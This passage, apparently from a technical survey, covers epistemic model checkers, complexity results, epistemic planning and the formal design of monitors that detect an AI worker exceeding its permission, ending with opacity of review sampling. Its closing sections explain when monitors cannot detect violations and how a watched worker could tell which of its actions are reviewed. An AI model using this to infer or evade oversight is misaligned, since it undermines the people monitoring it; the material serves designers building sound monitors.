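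Symbolic checkers usually store such formulas as *binary decision diagrams*. A diagram tests one variable at a time in a fixed order, branches on the result, and stores identical parts only once. The order can greatly affect the diagram's size. With 30 workers, a diagram of the law that tests each worker's $f$ and $l$ next to each other needs only a few nodes per worker, but one that tests all the logs before the violations needs a separate branch for each of more than a billion combinations of log entries.

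### Three model checkers

SMCDEL is a symbolic checker for dynamic epistemic logic. Its input is a text file with the vocabulary, the law and the observed facts, followed by questions. The repository, jrclogic's *SMCDEL*, uses numbers for the facts. With 1 for $f$ and 2 for $l$, and leaving out the coordinator, the logging example looks like this:

```
VARS 1,2
LAW  ((~ 2) | 1)
OBS  monitor: 2
     worker:  1
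WHERE?
     monitor knows whether 1
```

By the calculation above, the answer is the single state where both facts are true. A question can also include an announcement. The repository's example is to find the states where Alice, one of three children, knows whether she is muddy after someone announces that at least one of them is. She knows if she is the only muddy child. The formula also counts as true where nobody is muddy, because nobody can truthfully make the announcement there. A user who forgets this convention may think the announcement succeeded in that state, when it could not have been truthfully made.

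Gattinger, Volpe and colleagues (2024) released version 1.3.0 of SMCDEL in April 2024, and the package's download page, Hackage's *smcdel* (2024), lists a maintainer. Behnke and colleagues, who were still working on extensions in 2025, report that symbolic structures outperform explicit models in benchmarks. In the course chapter *Epistemic Logic with SMCDEL*, Mulhern says the program can handle thousands or millions of states and warns that the online and installed versions differ in syntax.

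MCK checks protocols that run over time. *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* (Alpturer, Huang and van der Meyden, 2025) describes its input as a program. The designer declares the environment's variables, their possible initial values and the code that changes them in each round. The designer then writes a protocol for each agent and marks the variables that agent can observe. Every variable must have finitely many values. The formulas can combine knowledge and common knowledge with statements about time, such as "at all future times". MCK also lets the designer choose how much agents remember.

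MCMAS takes an interpreted system as input. For each agent, the designer lists the local states, the actions, and which actions the agent may take in each local state, and then specifies how the agents' joint actions change the global state. An agent remembers only what its current local state holds. MCMAS supports temporal operators, all the group operators, and alternating-time temporal logic, which can express that a group of agents has a strategy for reaching a goal.

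Lomuscio and Penczek illustrate such checkers with a puzzle by David Chaum. Some cryptographers have had dinner, and either one of them or the US National Security Agency has paid. They want to know which, without exposing a colleague. Each pair of neighbours tosses a coin that only those two can see. Each cryptographer then announces whether the two coins they can see are the same or different, but one who has paid says the opposite. If an odd number say "different", a cryptographer paid. The condition to check is that, in this case, each cryptographer who did not pay then knows that one of the others did, but not which one. By 2007, checkers had verified this for eight and more cryptographers, in models of about $10^{36}$ states.

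| | SMCDEL | MCK | MCMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Vocabulary, law, observed facts, events | Program for the environment and each agent | Local states, actions and transitions |
| Logic | Dynamic epistemic logic | Knowledge, common knowledge, time | Knowledge of agents and groups, time, strategies |
| What agents remember | Everything | The designer chooses | Whatever is in the current local state |
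| Status | Version 1.3.0 in April 2024, with a named maintainer | In use in 2025, with new functions for synthesis | "Experimental" in 2007; still cited as an available checker in 2025 |
| Published results | Thousands or millions of states | Simultaneous agreement among up to 6 agents in 73 seconds | Symbolic checkers of this kind handled about $10^{36}$ states for the cryptographers |

### How the memory assumption changes the verdict

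In the timed version of the logging example, the worker acts at time 1, any log entry appears at time 2, and a clean-up job empties the log at time 3. MCK can evaluate a formula about the monitor's knowledge under several assumptions about what the monitor's local state contains. In the *observational* semantics, it contains only what the monitor observes now. The *clock* semantics adds the current time, and *perfect recall* adds all earlier observations.

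| Statement about the monitor | Current observation only | Observation and clock | Everything so far, with a clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| It knows $f$ at time 2, when the log has an entry | True | True | True |
| It knows $f$ at time 3, after the job has removed that entry | False | False | True |
| It knows at time 2, when the log is empty, that no entry is coming | False | True | True |

The second row can be calculated symbolically. The clean-up job makes $l$ false. When an event changes a fact, SMCDEL keeps the old value under a new name, here $l^\circ$, so the law becomes $(l^\circ \to f) \wedge \neg l$. A monitor that remembers the log still observes $l^\circ$, which gives

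$$\|K_mf\| = \forall f\,\forall l\,\Big(\big((l^\circ \to f) \wedge \neg l\big) \to f\Big) = l^\circ.$$

It knows $f$ if there used to be an entry. A monitor that sees only the present log observes $l$ and not $l^\circ$:

$$\|K_mf\| = \forall f\,\forall l^\circ\,\Big(\big((l^\circ \to f) \wedge \neg l\big) \to f\Big) = l.$$

The law now requires $l$ to be false, so this monitor never knows $f$.

The cautious assumption about memory depends on the condition being checked. If the monitor has to know a basic fact, extra memory can only help, so the designer should check the condition with as little memory as the monitor might have. If the monitor must *not* know something, the designer should assume perfect recall. For example, the requirement "after the clean-up, the monitor does not know whether the worker exceeded its permission" passes if the monitor sees only the current log but fails if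 it remembers everything. Neither assumption is always safe for a nested condition such as "the monitor knows that the coordinator does not know $f$", because more memory helps the monitor but may also help the coordinator learn $f$.

It is usually better to model the memory the agent really has. A designer can add the one-bit variable that records whether the monitor has seen an entry and use the clock semantics. For a language-model agent that may lose the start of its context, checking the condition with and without that variable shows whether the loss matters.

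### How hard the checking problem is

Complexity theory measures how the time or memory needed for the hardest cases grows with the size of the input. A problem in P has an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially. A problem in PSPACE has one whose memory use grows polynomially, though its running time may still be exponential. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in PSPACE, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them.

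| Language of the formula | Model given as a list of worlds | Model given symbolically |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic logic | P | PSPACE-complete |
| With public announcements | P | PSPACE-complete |
| Full dynamic epistemic logic | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

When a model is stored as a list of worlds, public announcements take little computation because they only delete worlds. Other events can multiply the worlds, so building each updated model in turn may take exponential space. Aucher and Schwarzentruber's algorithm avoids this by never building the updated models. To check what an agent knows after several events, it goes through each combination of a world and a sequence of events that the agent cannot rule out. It tests the events' preconditions one after another, then discards the combination before trying the next. It therefore needs little memory, but it may have to try exponentially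 many combinations.

Restricting the kinds of events does not always make checking easy. De Haan and van de Pol found that the problem can be solved in polynomial time when there is a single agent, each update has a single designated event, and no event changes basic facts. With two agents and three basic facts, the problem is PSPACE-hard even if every event is a semi-private announcement, such as the monitor opening the log while the worker looks on. But the hard cases contain long sequences of such events, so a designer who checks two or three messages will not encounter them.

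The right-hand column shows the result that Behnke and colleagues published in November 2025. They prove hardness with *quantified Boolean formulas*, which have the form "for all values of $P_1$ there are values of $P_2$ such that for all values of $P_3$ …", where each $P_i$ is a set of variables. Deciding whether such a formula is true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. For each set $P_i$ they introduce an agent that observes every variable outside it. "Agent $i$ knows" then means "for all values of $P_i$", and "agent $i$ considers it possible" means "for some values of $P_i$". A chain of nested knowledge statements can therefore express any quantified Boolean formula without any messages.

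Symbolic models are still a reasonable choice despite this. A symbolic description can be exponentially shorter than the list of worlds, so an algorithm that takes polynomial time in the length of the list may take exponential time in the length of the description. Behnke and colleagues recommend writing the system in symbolic form from the start to avoid ever building the full list.

They also give an algorithm that needs only polynomial memory. It keeps announcements as a list of formulas and tries every combination of truth values one at a time, which takes exponential time. SMCDEL instead computes a new diagram for the law after each announcement, which is fast in practice but can run out of memory. For example, if someone announces that at least one of the pairs $p_1 \wedge p_{n+1},\ p_2 \wedge p_{n+2},\ \ldots,\ p_n \wedge p_{2n}$ is true, and the diagram tests the variables in numerical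 order, the new law's diagram needs $2^{n+1}$ nodes, or about two billion for 30 pairs.

### Computing a protocol from its knowledge conditions

A designer can also write the knowledge condition itself into the program, as in "if $K_mf$, halt the worker", and have the computer work out what the monitor should look for. A program with such tests is a *knowledge-based program*. No machine can run it directly, so an implementation replaces each test with a condition on the agent's local state that is true in exactly the same situations. For the monitor at time 2, $K_mf$ reduces to $l$, as calculated above, so the monitor should halt the worker if the log has an entry.

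Agents' knowledge depends on which runs are possible, the possible runs depend on what the agents do, and what they do depends on what they know. Because of this circularity, a knowledge-based program may have no implementation, or several. Under the clock semantics, it has exactly one if its tests contain no statements about other times. An agent's knowledge at time 3 then depends only on the situations possible at time 3, which depend on earlier actions. A computer can therefore find the implementation by working out the tests for time 0, then the resulting actions, then the tests for time 1, and so on.

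Alpturer and colleagues applied MCK to a problem where the right test is far from obvious. Each of $n$ agents starts with a preferred value, and up to $t$ of them may crash. The agents that have not failed must all decide on the same value in the same round, and some agent must have started with that value. Deciding simultaneously requires a form of common knowledge. In the knowledge-based program, an agent waits until it believes the nonfaulty agents have common belief that some agent started with value $v$, and then decides on the lowest such $v$. Here, an agent "believes" a statement if it knows that the statement is true unless the agent itself is faulty.

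The implementation depends on what the agents tell each other. In FloodSet, the simplest protocol studied, each agent repeatedly sends everyone all the values it has seen. The textbook version decides after $t+1$ rounds. By then at least one round must have passed without a new crash, and in such a round all the surviving agents end up with the same set of values. Checking with MCK showed that this is sometimes later than necessary. With three agents of which two may crash, the agents can decide after two rounds instead of three. In general, if $t$ is at least $n-1$, then $n-1$ rounds are enough, because either one of those rounds passed without a crash or only one agent is left, in which case agreement is guaranteed.

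Alpturer and colleagues then let each agent also count the messages it received in the latest round. This sometimes allows an even earlier decision, because an agent that receives only its own message knows that all the others have crashed. A count of two doesn't allow an earlier decision. Also remembering the previous count made no difference in any case they checked, although it does help in the variant of the problem where agents may decide at different times. They later proved by hand that these findings hold for any number of agents.

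They ran the experiments on one core of a desktop computer and stopped each run after ten minutes.

| Agents | Possible crashes | FloodSet: check | FloodSet: synthesise | With message count: check | With message count: synthesise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 s | 1.4 s | 0.5 s | 4.5 s |
| 4 | 2 | 2 s | 8 s | 23 s | 2 min 1 s |
| 4 | 4 | 3 s | 5 min 40 s | 28 s | Over 10 min |
| 5 | 2 | 35 s | 2 min 42 s | Over 10 min | Over 10 min |
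| 5 | 5 | 72 s | Over 10 min | Over 10 min | Over 10 min |
| 6 | 1 | 73 s | Over 10 min | Over 10 min | Over 10 min |
| 6 | 2 | Over 10 min | Over 10 min | Over 10 min | Over 10 min |

A longer time limit would not have helped much, since many of the unfinished runs had gone on for up to two days in earlier tests. With the previous count added, MCK could check at most three agents, which took about four and a half minutes. When agents may decide at different times, synthesis also handled at most three, even though the program for that problem contains no common knowledge.

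The number of states is evidently a poor guide to how hard a check will be. The cryptographers' $10^{36}$ states were manageable, but six agents exchanging sets of values were too many once two of them could crash. Alpturer and colleagues point out that every round involves $n(n-1)$ messages for $n$ agents, and that decision diagrams tend to cope with 100 to 200 yes-or-no variables. Common knowledge also slows checking, because it rules out some faster methods. MCK, using a different algorithm, took about two minutes for five agents in another protocol when they checked only that the agents decide correctly, and not that they decide as early as their knowledge allows.

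One recommended approach is for the designer to synthesise the protocol for a very small system, guess the general rule from the result, test the guess by model checking on slightly larger systems, and finally prove it. This suits a team of AI agents that all follow the same protocol, but it is less useful when the agents have many different roles, because a small version of the team may leave out the interaction that causes trouble.

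### Planning what to tell whom

In *epistemic planning* the designer does not write a protocol at all. The input is a starting model, a set of available events and a goal, and the planner searches for a sequence of events that reaches the goal. Suppose the log has an entry and the coordinator should learn about the violation without the guilty worker knowing that it has:

$$K_cf \wedge \neg K_wK_cf.$$

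If the available events are a public announcement of $f$ and the monitor's private report, the planner should choose the report, because the announcement achieves the first half of the goal but prevents the second.

Checking whether a given plan works is ordinary model checking, but finding one can be much harder, because nothing limits the length of the plan or the size of the models it produces. Briglia, Fabiano and Mariani (2025) explain in *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics* that a fixed vocabulary allows only finitely many combinations of basic facts, but the same combination can occur in any number of worlds that differ in what the agents believe there. The general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every planning problem, whether a plan exists.

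Researchers have therefore looked for restrictions that make it decidable. An important one limits the *modal depth* of the preconditions, which is the number of knowledge operators nested inside one another. The condition $f$ has depth 0, $K_mf$ has depth 1 and $K_cK_mf$ has depth 2.

| Preconditions | Changes to basic facts | Does an algorithm exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 | None, or changes that depend only on basic facts | Yes |
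| Depth at most 1 | Changes that depend only on basic facts | No |
| Depth at most 1 | None | No (proved in April 2026) |
| Depth at most 2 | None | No |

The third row was open until *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (Achilleos, 2026) proved undecidability for two or more agents, even if indistinguishability is an equivalence relation. The proof uses a tile puzzle called Post's correspondence problem. Each tile has one string of zeros and ones on the top and another on the bottom. The question is whether tiles from a given set can be laid in a row, with repeats allowed, so that the top and bottom rows spell the same string. No algorithm can answer this for every set of tiles.

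Achilleos turns each set of tiles into a planning problem. The model contains two paths of worlds, one for each row. In the first stage of a plan, each event adds a tile by lengthening both paths. A special event ends this stage. After that, each event removes the last symbol from each path, and if the two symbols differ, the plan can no longer succeed. The plan reaches its goal only if both paths shrink to nothing, which means that the rows were equal. Preconditions of depth 1 are enough because the neighbouring worlds alone show whether a world is at the end of a path. To keep the worlds in order, the links along each path alternate between pairs of worlds that agent 1 cannot tell apart and pairs that agent 2 cannot tell apart.

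This result matters to designers because the monitor's private report, with precondition $K_mf$ and no changes to basic facts, belongs to this class. Honest agents that report only what they know will typically need such preconditions. Some planning problems with these messages may be easy, but a planner that accepts any problem in the class is not guaranteed to return an answer.

Limiting plans to a fixed number of steps makes the problem decidable again, because there are only finitely many to try. Bolander, Burigana and Montali (2024) instead limit how deeply the planner reasons in *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning*. After each event, their algorithm shrinks the model to the smallest one that satisfies the same formulas up to depth $b$. For a fixed vocabulary and set of agents, only finitely many such models exist, so the search must end.

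Finitely many can still be a great many. With $p$ basic facts and $a$ agents, let $N_b$ be the largest possible number of situations that formulas of depth $b$ can tell apart. Then

$$N_0 = 2^p, \qquad N_b = 2^{\,p + a N_{b-1}}.$$

The logging example has two facts and three agents, so there are at most 4 situations at depth 0, 16,384 at depth 1 and $2^{49154}$ at depth 2. In general, the worst-case running time is a tower of $b+1$ exponentials.

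The limit can also cause the search to miss plans. If the preconditions have depth $c$ and the goal has depth $o$, a bound of $cu + o$ is enough to find any plan of up to $u$ steps. For example, three reports with preconditions of depth 1 and a goal of depth 2 give a bound of 5. The search may still succeed with a lower bound, sometimes by finding a longer plan that needs less reasoning. Bolander and colleagues start with a low bound and raise it step by step, which eventually finds a plan if there is one. If there is none, the search may go on forever, which is unavoidable in some cases because the problem is undecidable.

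The method can save a lot of time. In one test, an agent has to turn on several switches, each in view of a different colleague, while everyone else thinks that nothing has happened. The goal concerns only the switches, so the planner can ignore who believes what. With eight switches, the planner took 16 seconds, while a standard search took five minutes. With nine, the planner took three minutes, and the standard search had not finished after 30 minutes. This is the most favourable case, since a goal such as $K_cf \wedge \neg K_wK_cf$ requires the planner to track the beliefs it can ignore here. Briglia and colleagues speed up the search itself by training a neural network to estimate how far each model is from the goal, so that the planner tries the most promising events first.

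## What a monitor must know

A monitor that may halt the worker only after a violation must know that a violation has occurred before halting it. A monitor that never halts the worker also obeys this rule, so the designer must specify which violations the monitor has to detect and how soon. Engineers have long faced the same question with machines whose sensors show only part of what happens inside. They call a system *diagnosable* if the observer eventually learns of every fault.

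As in the timed logging example, let $f$ mean that the worker has exceeded its permission at some time so far, so once $f$ is true, it stays true. The monitor gets one observation at each step, has a clock and remembers everything it has observed. The formula $\Box\varphi$ means "$\varphi$ is true now and at every later time", and $\Diamond\varphi$ means "$\varphi$ is true now or at some later time". For a number $D$, $\Diamond_{\leq D}\varphi$ means "$\varphi$ is true now or within the next $D$ steps", and $Y^D\varphi$ means "$\varphi$ was true $D$ steps ago". The symbol $\vee$ means "or".

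| Requirement | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate detection | $\Box(f \to K_m f)$ | Whenever there has been a violation, the monitor knows it |
| Eventual detection | $\Box(f \to \Diamond K_m f)$ | After every violation, the monitor at some point knows that there has been one |
| Detection within $D$ steps | $\Box(f \to \Diamond_{\leq D} K_m f)$ | The monitor knows this at most $D$ steps after the violation |
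| Certifying the past | $\Box(\neg f \to K_m \neg Y^D f)$ | As long as there has been no violation, the monitor knows that there was none up to $D$ steps ago |
| Several monitors | $\Box(f \to \Diamond_{\leq D}(K_1 f \vee K_2 f \vee \cdots))$ | At most $D$ steps after a violation, at least one monitor knows that there has been one |

### When a suitable monitor exists

These formulas describe knowledge and contain no alarms. To connect them to a device that someone could build, treat a monitor as a rule that assigns "alarm" or "no alarm" to every possible sequence of observations. The designer wants two things from it:

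- The alarm is never on while $f$ is false.
- If a violation occurs at time $i$, the alarm is on at time $i+D$ and at every later time.

*Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past* proves that such a monitor exists if and only if $\Box(f \to \Diamond_{\leq D} K_m f)$ is true in the system.

Suppose first that the formula is true. Let the alarm be on exactly when $K_m f$ is true. A monitor can follow this rule because $K_m f$ depends only on what the monitor has observed. There are no false alarms, because the monitor can never rule out the actual history and so cannot know $f$ when $f$ is false there. If a violation occurs at time $i$, the formula guarantees that the monitor knows $f$ by time $i+D$. The monitor forgets nothing and $f$ stays true, so it knows $f$ from then on and the alarm stays on.

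Suppose a suitable monitor exists and a violation occurs at time $i$. The alarm is on at time $i+D$, and it would also be on after any other history with the same observations. If $f$ were false in one of those histories, the alarm would be a false alarm, which the first requirement forbids. So $f$ is true in all of them, which means the monitor knows $f$ at time $i+D$.

The second half applies the argument behind Moses's Knowledge of Preconditions principle to sounding an alarm. A designer can use the result to check whether any monitor could do the job before building one. If the formula is false, the designer has to let the monitor observe more, give it more time, or restrict what the rest of the system can do.

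### How long detection takes

*Runtime Verification* compares four systems that show how the requirements differ. In each, the monitor sees the signal $p$ at every step of a fault-free run.

| What the monitor sees when there is a fault | Best possible detection |
|---|---|
| $p$ at the fault and for one more step, then $r$ forever | Within 2 steps |
| $p$ forever | None |
| No signal at the fault, then $p$ forever | Immediate |
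| $p$ at the fault and for any finite number of further steps, then $r$ forever | Eventual, with no limit on the delay |

The system with the missing signal depends on memory. One step after the fault the monitor sees $p$ again, as it would in a normal run, and it knows about the fault only because it remembers the gap. (One passage in the notes lists this system among those without immediate detection, but a later example correctly gives it a delay of 0.)

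The logging example fits the same scheme. Suppose the worker may exceed its permission at any step, but at most once, and the monitor checks the log at every step. As before, the log contains no false entries. What the monitor can achieve depends on what the designer can guarantee about the log.

If an entry always appears within three steps of the violation, then $D = 3$ works, because by then the monitor has seen an entry, which proves $f$. If the entry can take the full three steps, no smaller $D$ works, because until then the monitor sees an empty log, as it would if the worker had done nothing wrong.

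If an entry always appears but may take any length of time, the monitor can achieve only eventual detection, because for any $D$ the designer proposes, there is a run in which the entry takes longer.

If a log entry may never appear, no monitor can satisfy even the eventual requirement, because the monitor's observations in a run with an unlogged violation are always the same as in a run with no violation. The monitor can still detect violations that reach the log, but the designer has to weaken the requirement to cover only those.

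In a finite-state model where every infinite path is a possible run, eventual detection always comes with a limit on the delay. If the model has $n$ states and a violation stays undetected for more than $n^2$ steps, some innocent run has the same observations over that time. There are only $n^2$ pairs of states, so the two runs, followed side by side, must reach some pair twice. Both could then repeat the steps in between forever, and the violation would never be detected. Eventual detection without a limit therefore requires the designer to add an assumption about infinite runs, such as "the entry is not delayed forever". No finite test can show that assumption to be false, so a designer should try to replace it with a deadline for the log.

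### Certifying that nothing went wrong

The original log could miss violations, so the monitor could never know that the worker had committed none. If the log is instead guaranteed to record every violation within three steps, and it is still empty at time 10, the monitor knows that no violation occurred up to time 7. It does not yet know whether one occurred in the last three steps.

For a single monitor, detecting violations within $D$ steps and certifying their absence up to $D$ steps ago are equivalent requirements. Certification fails if a history without a violation gives the monitor the same observations as one in which a violation occurred at least $D$ steps ago. The two histories still match when both are cut off exactly $D$ steps after the violation, because the monitor observed the same things at every step. The monitor therefore does not know about the violation after $D$ steps,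 and detection fails too. Conversely, if detection fails, the two histories that the monitor cannot distinguish are also a counterexample to certification. A coordinator that waits for the monitor's clearance can therefore rely on it only for actions at least $D$ steps old.

The equivalence fails when several monitors watch different parts of the system. Suppose a device tests itself when it starts. If the test succeeds, the device sends a report on one of two channels, and if it fails, the device sends nothing. Two monitors each read a different channel. After a successful test, the monitor that receives the report knows at once that there was no fault. After a failed test, neither monitor ever knows whether there was a fault, because neither can rule out that the report went to the other.

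Suppose instead that the device reports each fault one step later, on one of the two channels. One of the monitors then always detects the fault within a step. But when there is no fault, neither monitor can certify that, because for all it knows the other has received a report.

In both devices, the monitors have distributed knowledge of a fact that neither knows on its own. If they combine their information after the failed test, they find that nobody received a report, which happens only if the test failed. The formula for several monitors requires one of them to know the fact on its own, so it rules out some designs in which a single message between the monitors would be enough for one to learn it.

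### Building the monitor

According to the proof above, the monitor should sound the alarm when it knows $f$. The standard way to compute whether it knows $f$ is to keep a list of every state the system could be in, given the observations so far. At each step, the monitor replaces the list with all the states that the system could reach from a listed state while producing the new observation. The monitor knows $f$, and sounds the alarm, when $f$ is true in every state on the list.

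The log with the three-step guarantee needs five states. In "clean", there has been no violation. In "pending 0", "pending 1" and "pending 2", a violation occurred zero, one or two steps ago, respectively, and has not yet reached the log. In "logged", an entry has appeared.

| What the monitor has observed | States on its list | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Clean | Off |
| An empty log once | Clean, pending 0 | Off |
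| An empty log twice | Clean, pending 0, pending 1 | Off |
| An empty log three or more times | Clean, pending 0, pending 1, pending 2 | Off |
| An entry | Logged | On |

After three empty logs the list stops growing, because a violation three steps old would have produced an entry. The list also provides the certificate of good conduct, since no state on it has a violation more than two steps old. If a clean-up job later empties the log, the alarm stays on because the list retains the earlier information and still contains only "logged". If the list becomes empty, the system has done something the model did not allow.

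The same method works for a monitor without a clock, which observes only some of the system's steps. Before processing each observation, the monitor adds to the list all the states that the system could have reached through unobserved steps. If the model contains assumptions about infinite runs, the designer also has to remove the states from which no run allowed by those assumptions can continue.

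A system with $n$ states has $2^n$ possible lists. The log monitor uses only five of its 32, but in other systems the number used grows exponentially. Suppose a worker handles one task per step, and the monitor sees whether each task is marked private. At most once in a run, the worker opens a certain file, which is a violation if the current task is private. The monitor cannot see the file being opened, but it sees a receipt exactly $k$ steps later and must then know whether the task $k$ steps ago was private. Because the receipt could come at any step, the monitor must remember the marks of the last $k$ tasks until it does, and these marks have $2^k$ possible combinations. The system itself needs only $2k+3$ states: one before the file is opened, two for each step of the wait, depending on whether the opening was a violation, and two after the receipt. With $k = 30$, the system has 63 states,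 but any monitor that detects the violation within 30 steps must distinguish more than a billion situations.

This matters less while the monitor is running, because a monitor that updates its list as it goes needs one bit of memory for each state of the system, or 63 bits here. The exponential growth arises when someone writes out the whole monitor in advance or examines everything it could ever come to know.

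### How hard it is to check the requirements

A computer can check detection within $D$ steps without the lists. The requirement fails exactly when two runs have the same observations, but one has a violation at some time $i$ and the other has none up to time $i+D$. The computer can search for such a pair by running two copies of the model side by side, which takes time polynomial in the size of the model and $D$.

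More general requirements take more computation. In the table, a formula is free of alternation if no agent's $K$ contains another agent's $K$. All the monitor formulas so far are free of alternation. In every row, agents have clocks and perfect recall. EXPSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with memory that grows at most exponentially with the size of the input. A problem is nonelementary if no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the time needed to solve it.

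| What the computer has to check | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Detection within $D$ steps by one monitor | Polynomial time |
| Formulas free of alternation, about the present and future only | PSPACE-complete |
| Formulas free of alternation, with past operators and time limits | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Formulas about the present and future, with unlimited alternation | Nonelementary |

*Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past* proves the EXPSPACE result. Past operators increase the memory a monitor needs because two histories can end in the same state but differ in what happened earlier. The monitor's list must therefore record, with each state, everything about its past that the formula mentions. A formula can require exponentially many different records, so even a single list may need exponential memory.

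The proof that no more efficient method exists uses a tiling puzzle, in which a grid of $2^m$ columns must be filled with coloured tiles so that neighbouring edges match. A run of the system writes out the grid row by row, which puts vertical neighbours $2^m$ tiles apart, too far for a short formula to compare them directly. The system also marks two tiles of its choice, and the agent cannot see the marks. Since the agent cannot rule out any placement, it knows that "if the marks are on vertical neighbours, their colours match" only if *all* vertical neighbours match. A single $K$ therefore replaces exponentially many comparisons, and the problem is this hard even with one agent, one $K$ and no time limits.

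Designers can often avoid the computationally demanding case by putting the past into the model. Here $f$ already means "at some time so far", so the formula for eventual detection needs no past operator. This adds one bit to the model. Alternation is harder to avoid. The condition $K_cK_m\neg f$, for a coordinator that resumes the work, has one level of alternation. For formulas about the present and future, the problem stays elementary for any fixed number of levels, although its complexity rises with each one.

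### Verdicts about a whole run

A designer may want the monitor to judge something other than whether a fault has occurred, such as whether the worker follows its instructions for the entire run. Let $\varphi$ be a property of a whole run, including its future. After each observation, the monitor gives one of three verdicts: "true" if it knows that the run has the property, "false" if it knows that it does not, and "?" otherwise. Two copies of the list method, one for $\varphi$ and one for $\neg\varphi$, can compute the verdict. A verdict of "true" or "false" never changes after later observations.

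Some properties leave the monitor at "?" forever. Suppose nothing is known about the worker in advance and the monitor sees all its actions. The property "the worker never deletes a file" becomes false as soon as the worker deletes one. But the monitor can never reach a verdict on "the worker keeps reporting back, however long it runs", because after any finite number of steps the worker might still report infinitely often or might never report again. A property is *monitorable* if, whatever the monitor has observed so far, some continuation would lead to a definite verdict. The reporting property becomes monitorable if the designer adds a deadline, such as one report in every ten steps.

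Monitorability is much weaker than diagnosability because it requires only that a verdict remain possible. When log entries may never appear, the property "the worker never exceeds its permission" is still monitorable, because as long as the log is empty, the worker could later commit a violation that gets logged. But the monitor may miss every violation that occurs.

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability more broadly, as the degree to which people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it works as intended. A system can have low monitorability in this sense even if every property its designers care about is monitorable in the logical sense.

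### Designing alarms for a spacecraft

Satellites carry components that watch for faults and raise alarms, because help from the ground may come too late. *Formal Design of Asynchronous Fault Detection and Identification Components Using Temporal Epistemic Logic* (Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, 2015) presents a method for designing such components from knowledge conditions. The engineer first states the condition $\beta$ that the alarm $A$ should signal, which may be a single fault, any of several faults or a sequence of events. The engineer then chooses one of three patterns.

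| Pattern | The alarm may be on only if | The alarm must be on |
|---|---|---|
| Exact delay | $\beta$ was true exactly $D$ steps ago | Exactly $D$ steps after $\beta$ is true |
| Bounded delay | $\beta$ was true at some point in the last $D$ steps | At some point in the $D$ steps after $\beta$ is true |
| Finite delay | $\beta$ was true at some earlier point | At some later point |

An alarm is *correct* if it satisfies the middle column and *complete* if it satisfies the right-hand column. Neither requirement is stated in terms of knowledge, so an engineer can check a finished component with ordinary tools for temporal logic. Knowledge matters when the engineer asks whether any alarm can meet the requirements.

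In practice, a monitor often cannot come to know $\beta$. For example, nobody can tell that a light bulb has burnt out until someone tries to switch it on. Bozzano and colleagues therefore let the engineer demand completeness only in the runs where the monitor can come to know $\beta$, a condition they call *trace diagnosability*. Their main example is a device with two sensors, each with its own battery. The monitor can detect that a battery is leaking only if the device stops drawing on it while it is charged, the charge falls anyway, and the monitor remembers that the battery was charged. Sensor faults are harder to diagnose because the monitor sees only whether the two readings differ. If at most one fault can occur, it never knows which sensor has failed.

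A bounded or finite alarm could still wait until the last permitted moment, so the engineer can also ask for a *maximal* alarm, which is on whenever the monitor knows that the condition in the middle column is true. Bozzano and colleagues prove that a correct alarm is on only when the monitor knows this. A correct and maximal alarm is therefore on exactly when the monitor knows this, and it is complete in every run where completeness is possible. For the log that may miss violations, such an alarm sounds as soon as an entry appears and never without one.

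The engineer first checks that each alarm can go off and is not always on. For example, an alarm that needs two simultaneous faults will never go off if the model allows only one. The program then builds the component by the list method and marks each list with the alarms that are on. It also marks the lists on which the monitor knows that $\beta$ has *not* occurred, which gives the recovery software the same three verdicts as above.

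The company Thales Alenia Space tried the method on a model of the ExoMars Trace Gas Orbiter in a project for the European Space Agency. The model had 11 components, 10 possible faults and 90 bits of variables, enough to describe about $10^{27}$ states. The finished component had 754 states, and a model checker confirmed that it was correct. Most of the faults could not be detected in every run, so without trace diagnosability there would have been no component to build. In a second project the spacecraft sent sensor readings at fixed intervals, and the engineers looked at three faults in each of two redundant units for measuring its motion. That component had 2,413 states. These results are encouraging about the exponential growth of the lists, at least for machines that engineers designed and can describe in full. (A trained agent is a different matter, because a model of it may leave out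 things it can do.)

### What the worker must not learn

Some information should stay hidden from the agent under watch. Suppose the monitor reviews only a sample of the worker's actions, and the designer wants the worker to treat every action as one that might be reviewed. *Opacity* is the condition that an observer never comes to know a given secret. Here the worker is the observer and the secret is that a particular action is in the sample:

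$$\Box\neg K_w(\text{sampled}).$$

Whatever the worker has observed, there must be a possible run with the same observations in which the action was not sampled.

This formula still allows the worker to know that the action was *not* sampled. That is acceptable when only the event itself is sensitive, such as someone's access to a confidential file. For a review sample it defeats the purpose, so the designer needs the two-sided condition

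$$\Box\big(\text{acted} \to \neg K_w(\text{sampled}) \wedge \neg K_w\neg(\text{sampled})\big),$$

where "acted" means that the worker has performed the action.

Because knowledge depends on the set of possible runs, how the monitor chooses its sample matters. If its program reviews every tenth action, every run in the model has the same schedule, so a worker that can count its actions knows which ones are sampled, even if nobody has told it. Choosing at random, with no visible difference between sampled and unsampled actions, satisfies the two-sided condition. But opacity rules out only certainty. If the monitor samples 1% of actions, the worker can still be 99% confident that a given action is not sampled, and a designer who wants to limit this confidence has to raise the sampling rate.

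Opacity also limits what the monitor can guarantee. Suppose the monitor can discover a certain kind of violation only by reviewing the action. If the worker does not know that its action is in the sample, there is a possible run in which it does the same thing and nobody reviews it, so a violation in that run is never detected. The designer therefore cannot both keep the sample secret and guarantee detection of every such violation, and has to accept either detection that is only probable or a worker that knows it is always under review.

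A monitor can also reveal a review by acting on it. If the monitor halts the worker only after reviewing an action, a halted worker knows that at least one of its actions was sampled. The designer should therefore require opacity only until the monitor intervenes.

Checking opacity is PSPACE-complete, which makes it harder than checking detection within $D$ steps. A computer can show that detection fails by finding one pair of matching runs. To show that opacity fails, it has to find a sequence of observations after which *every* matching run contains the secret, so it has to track all the compatible states.

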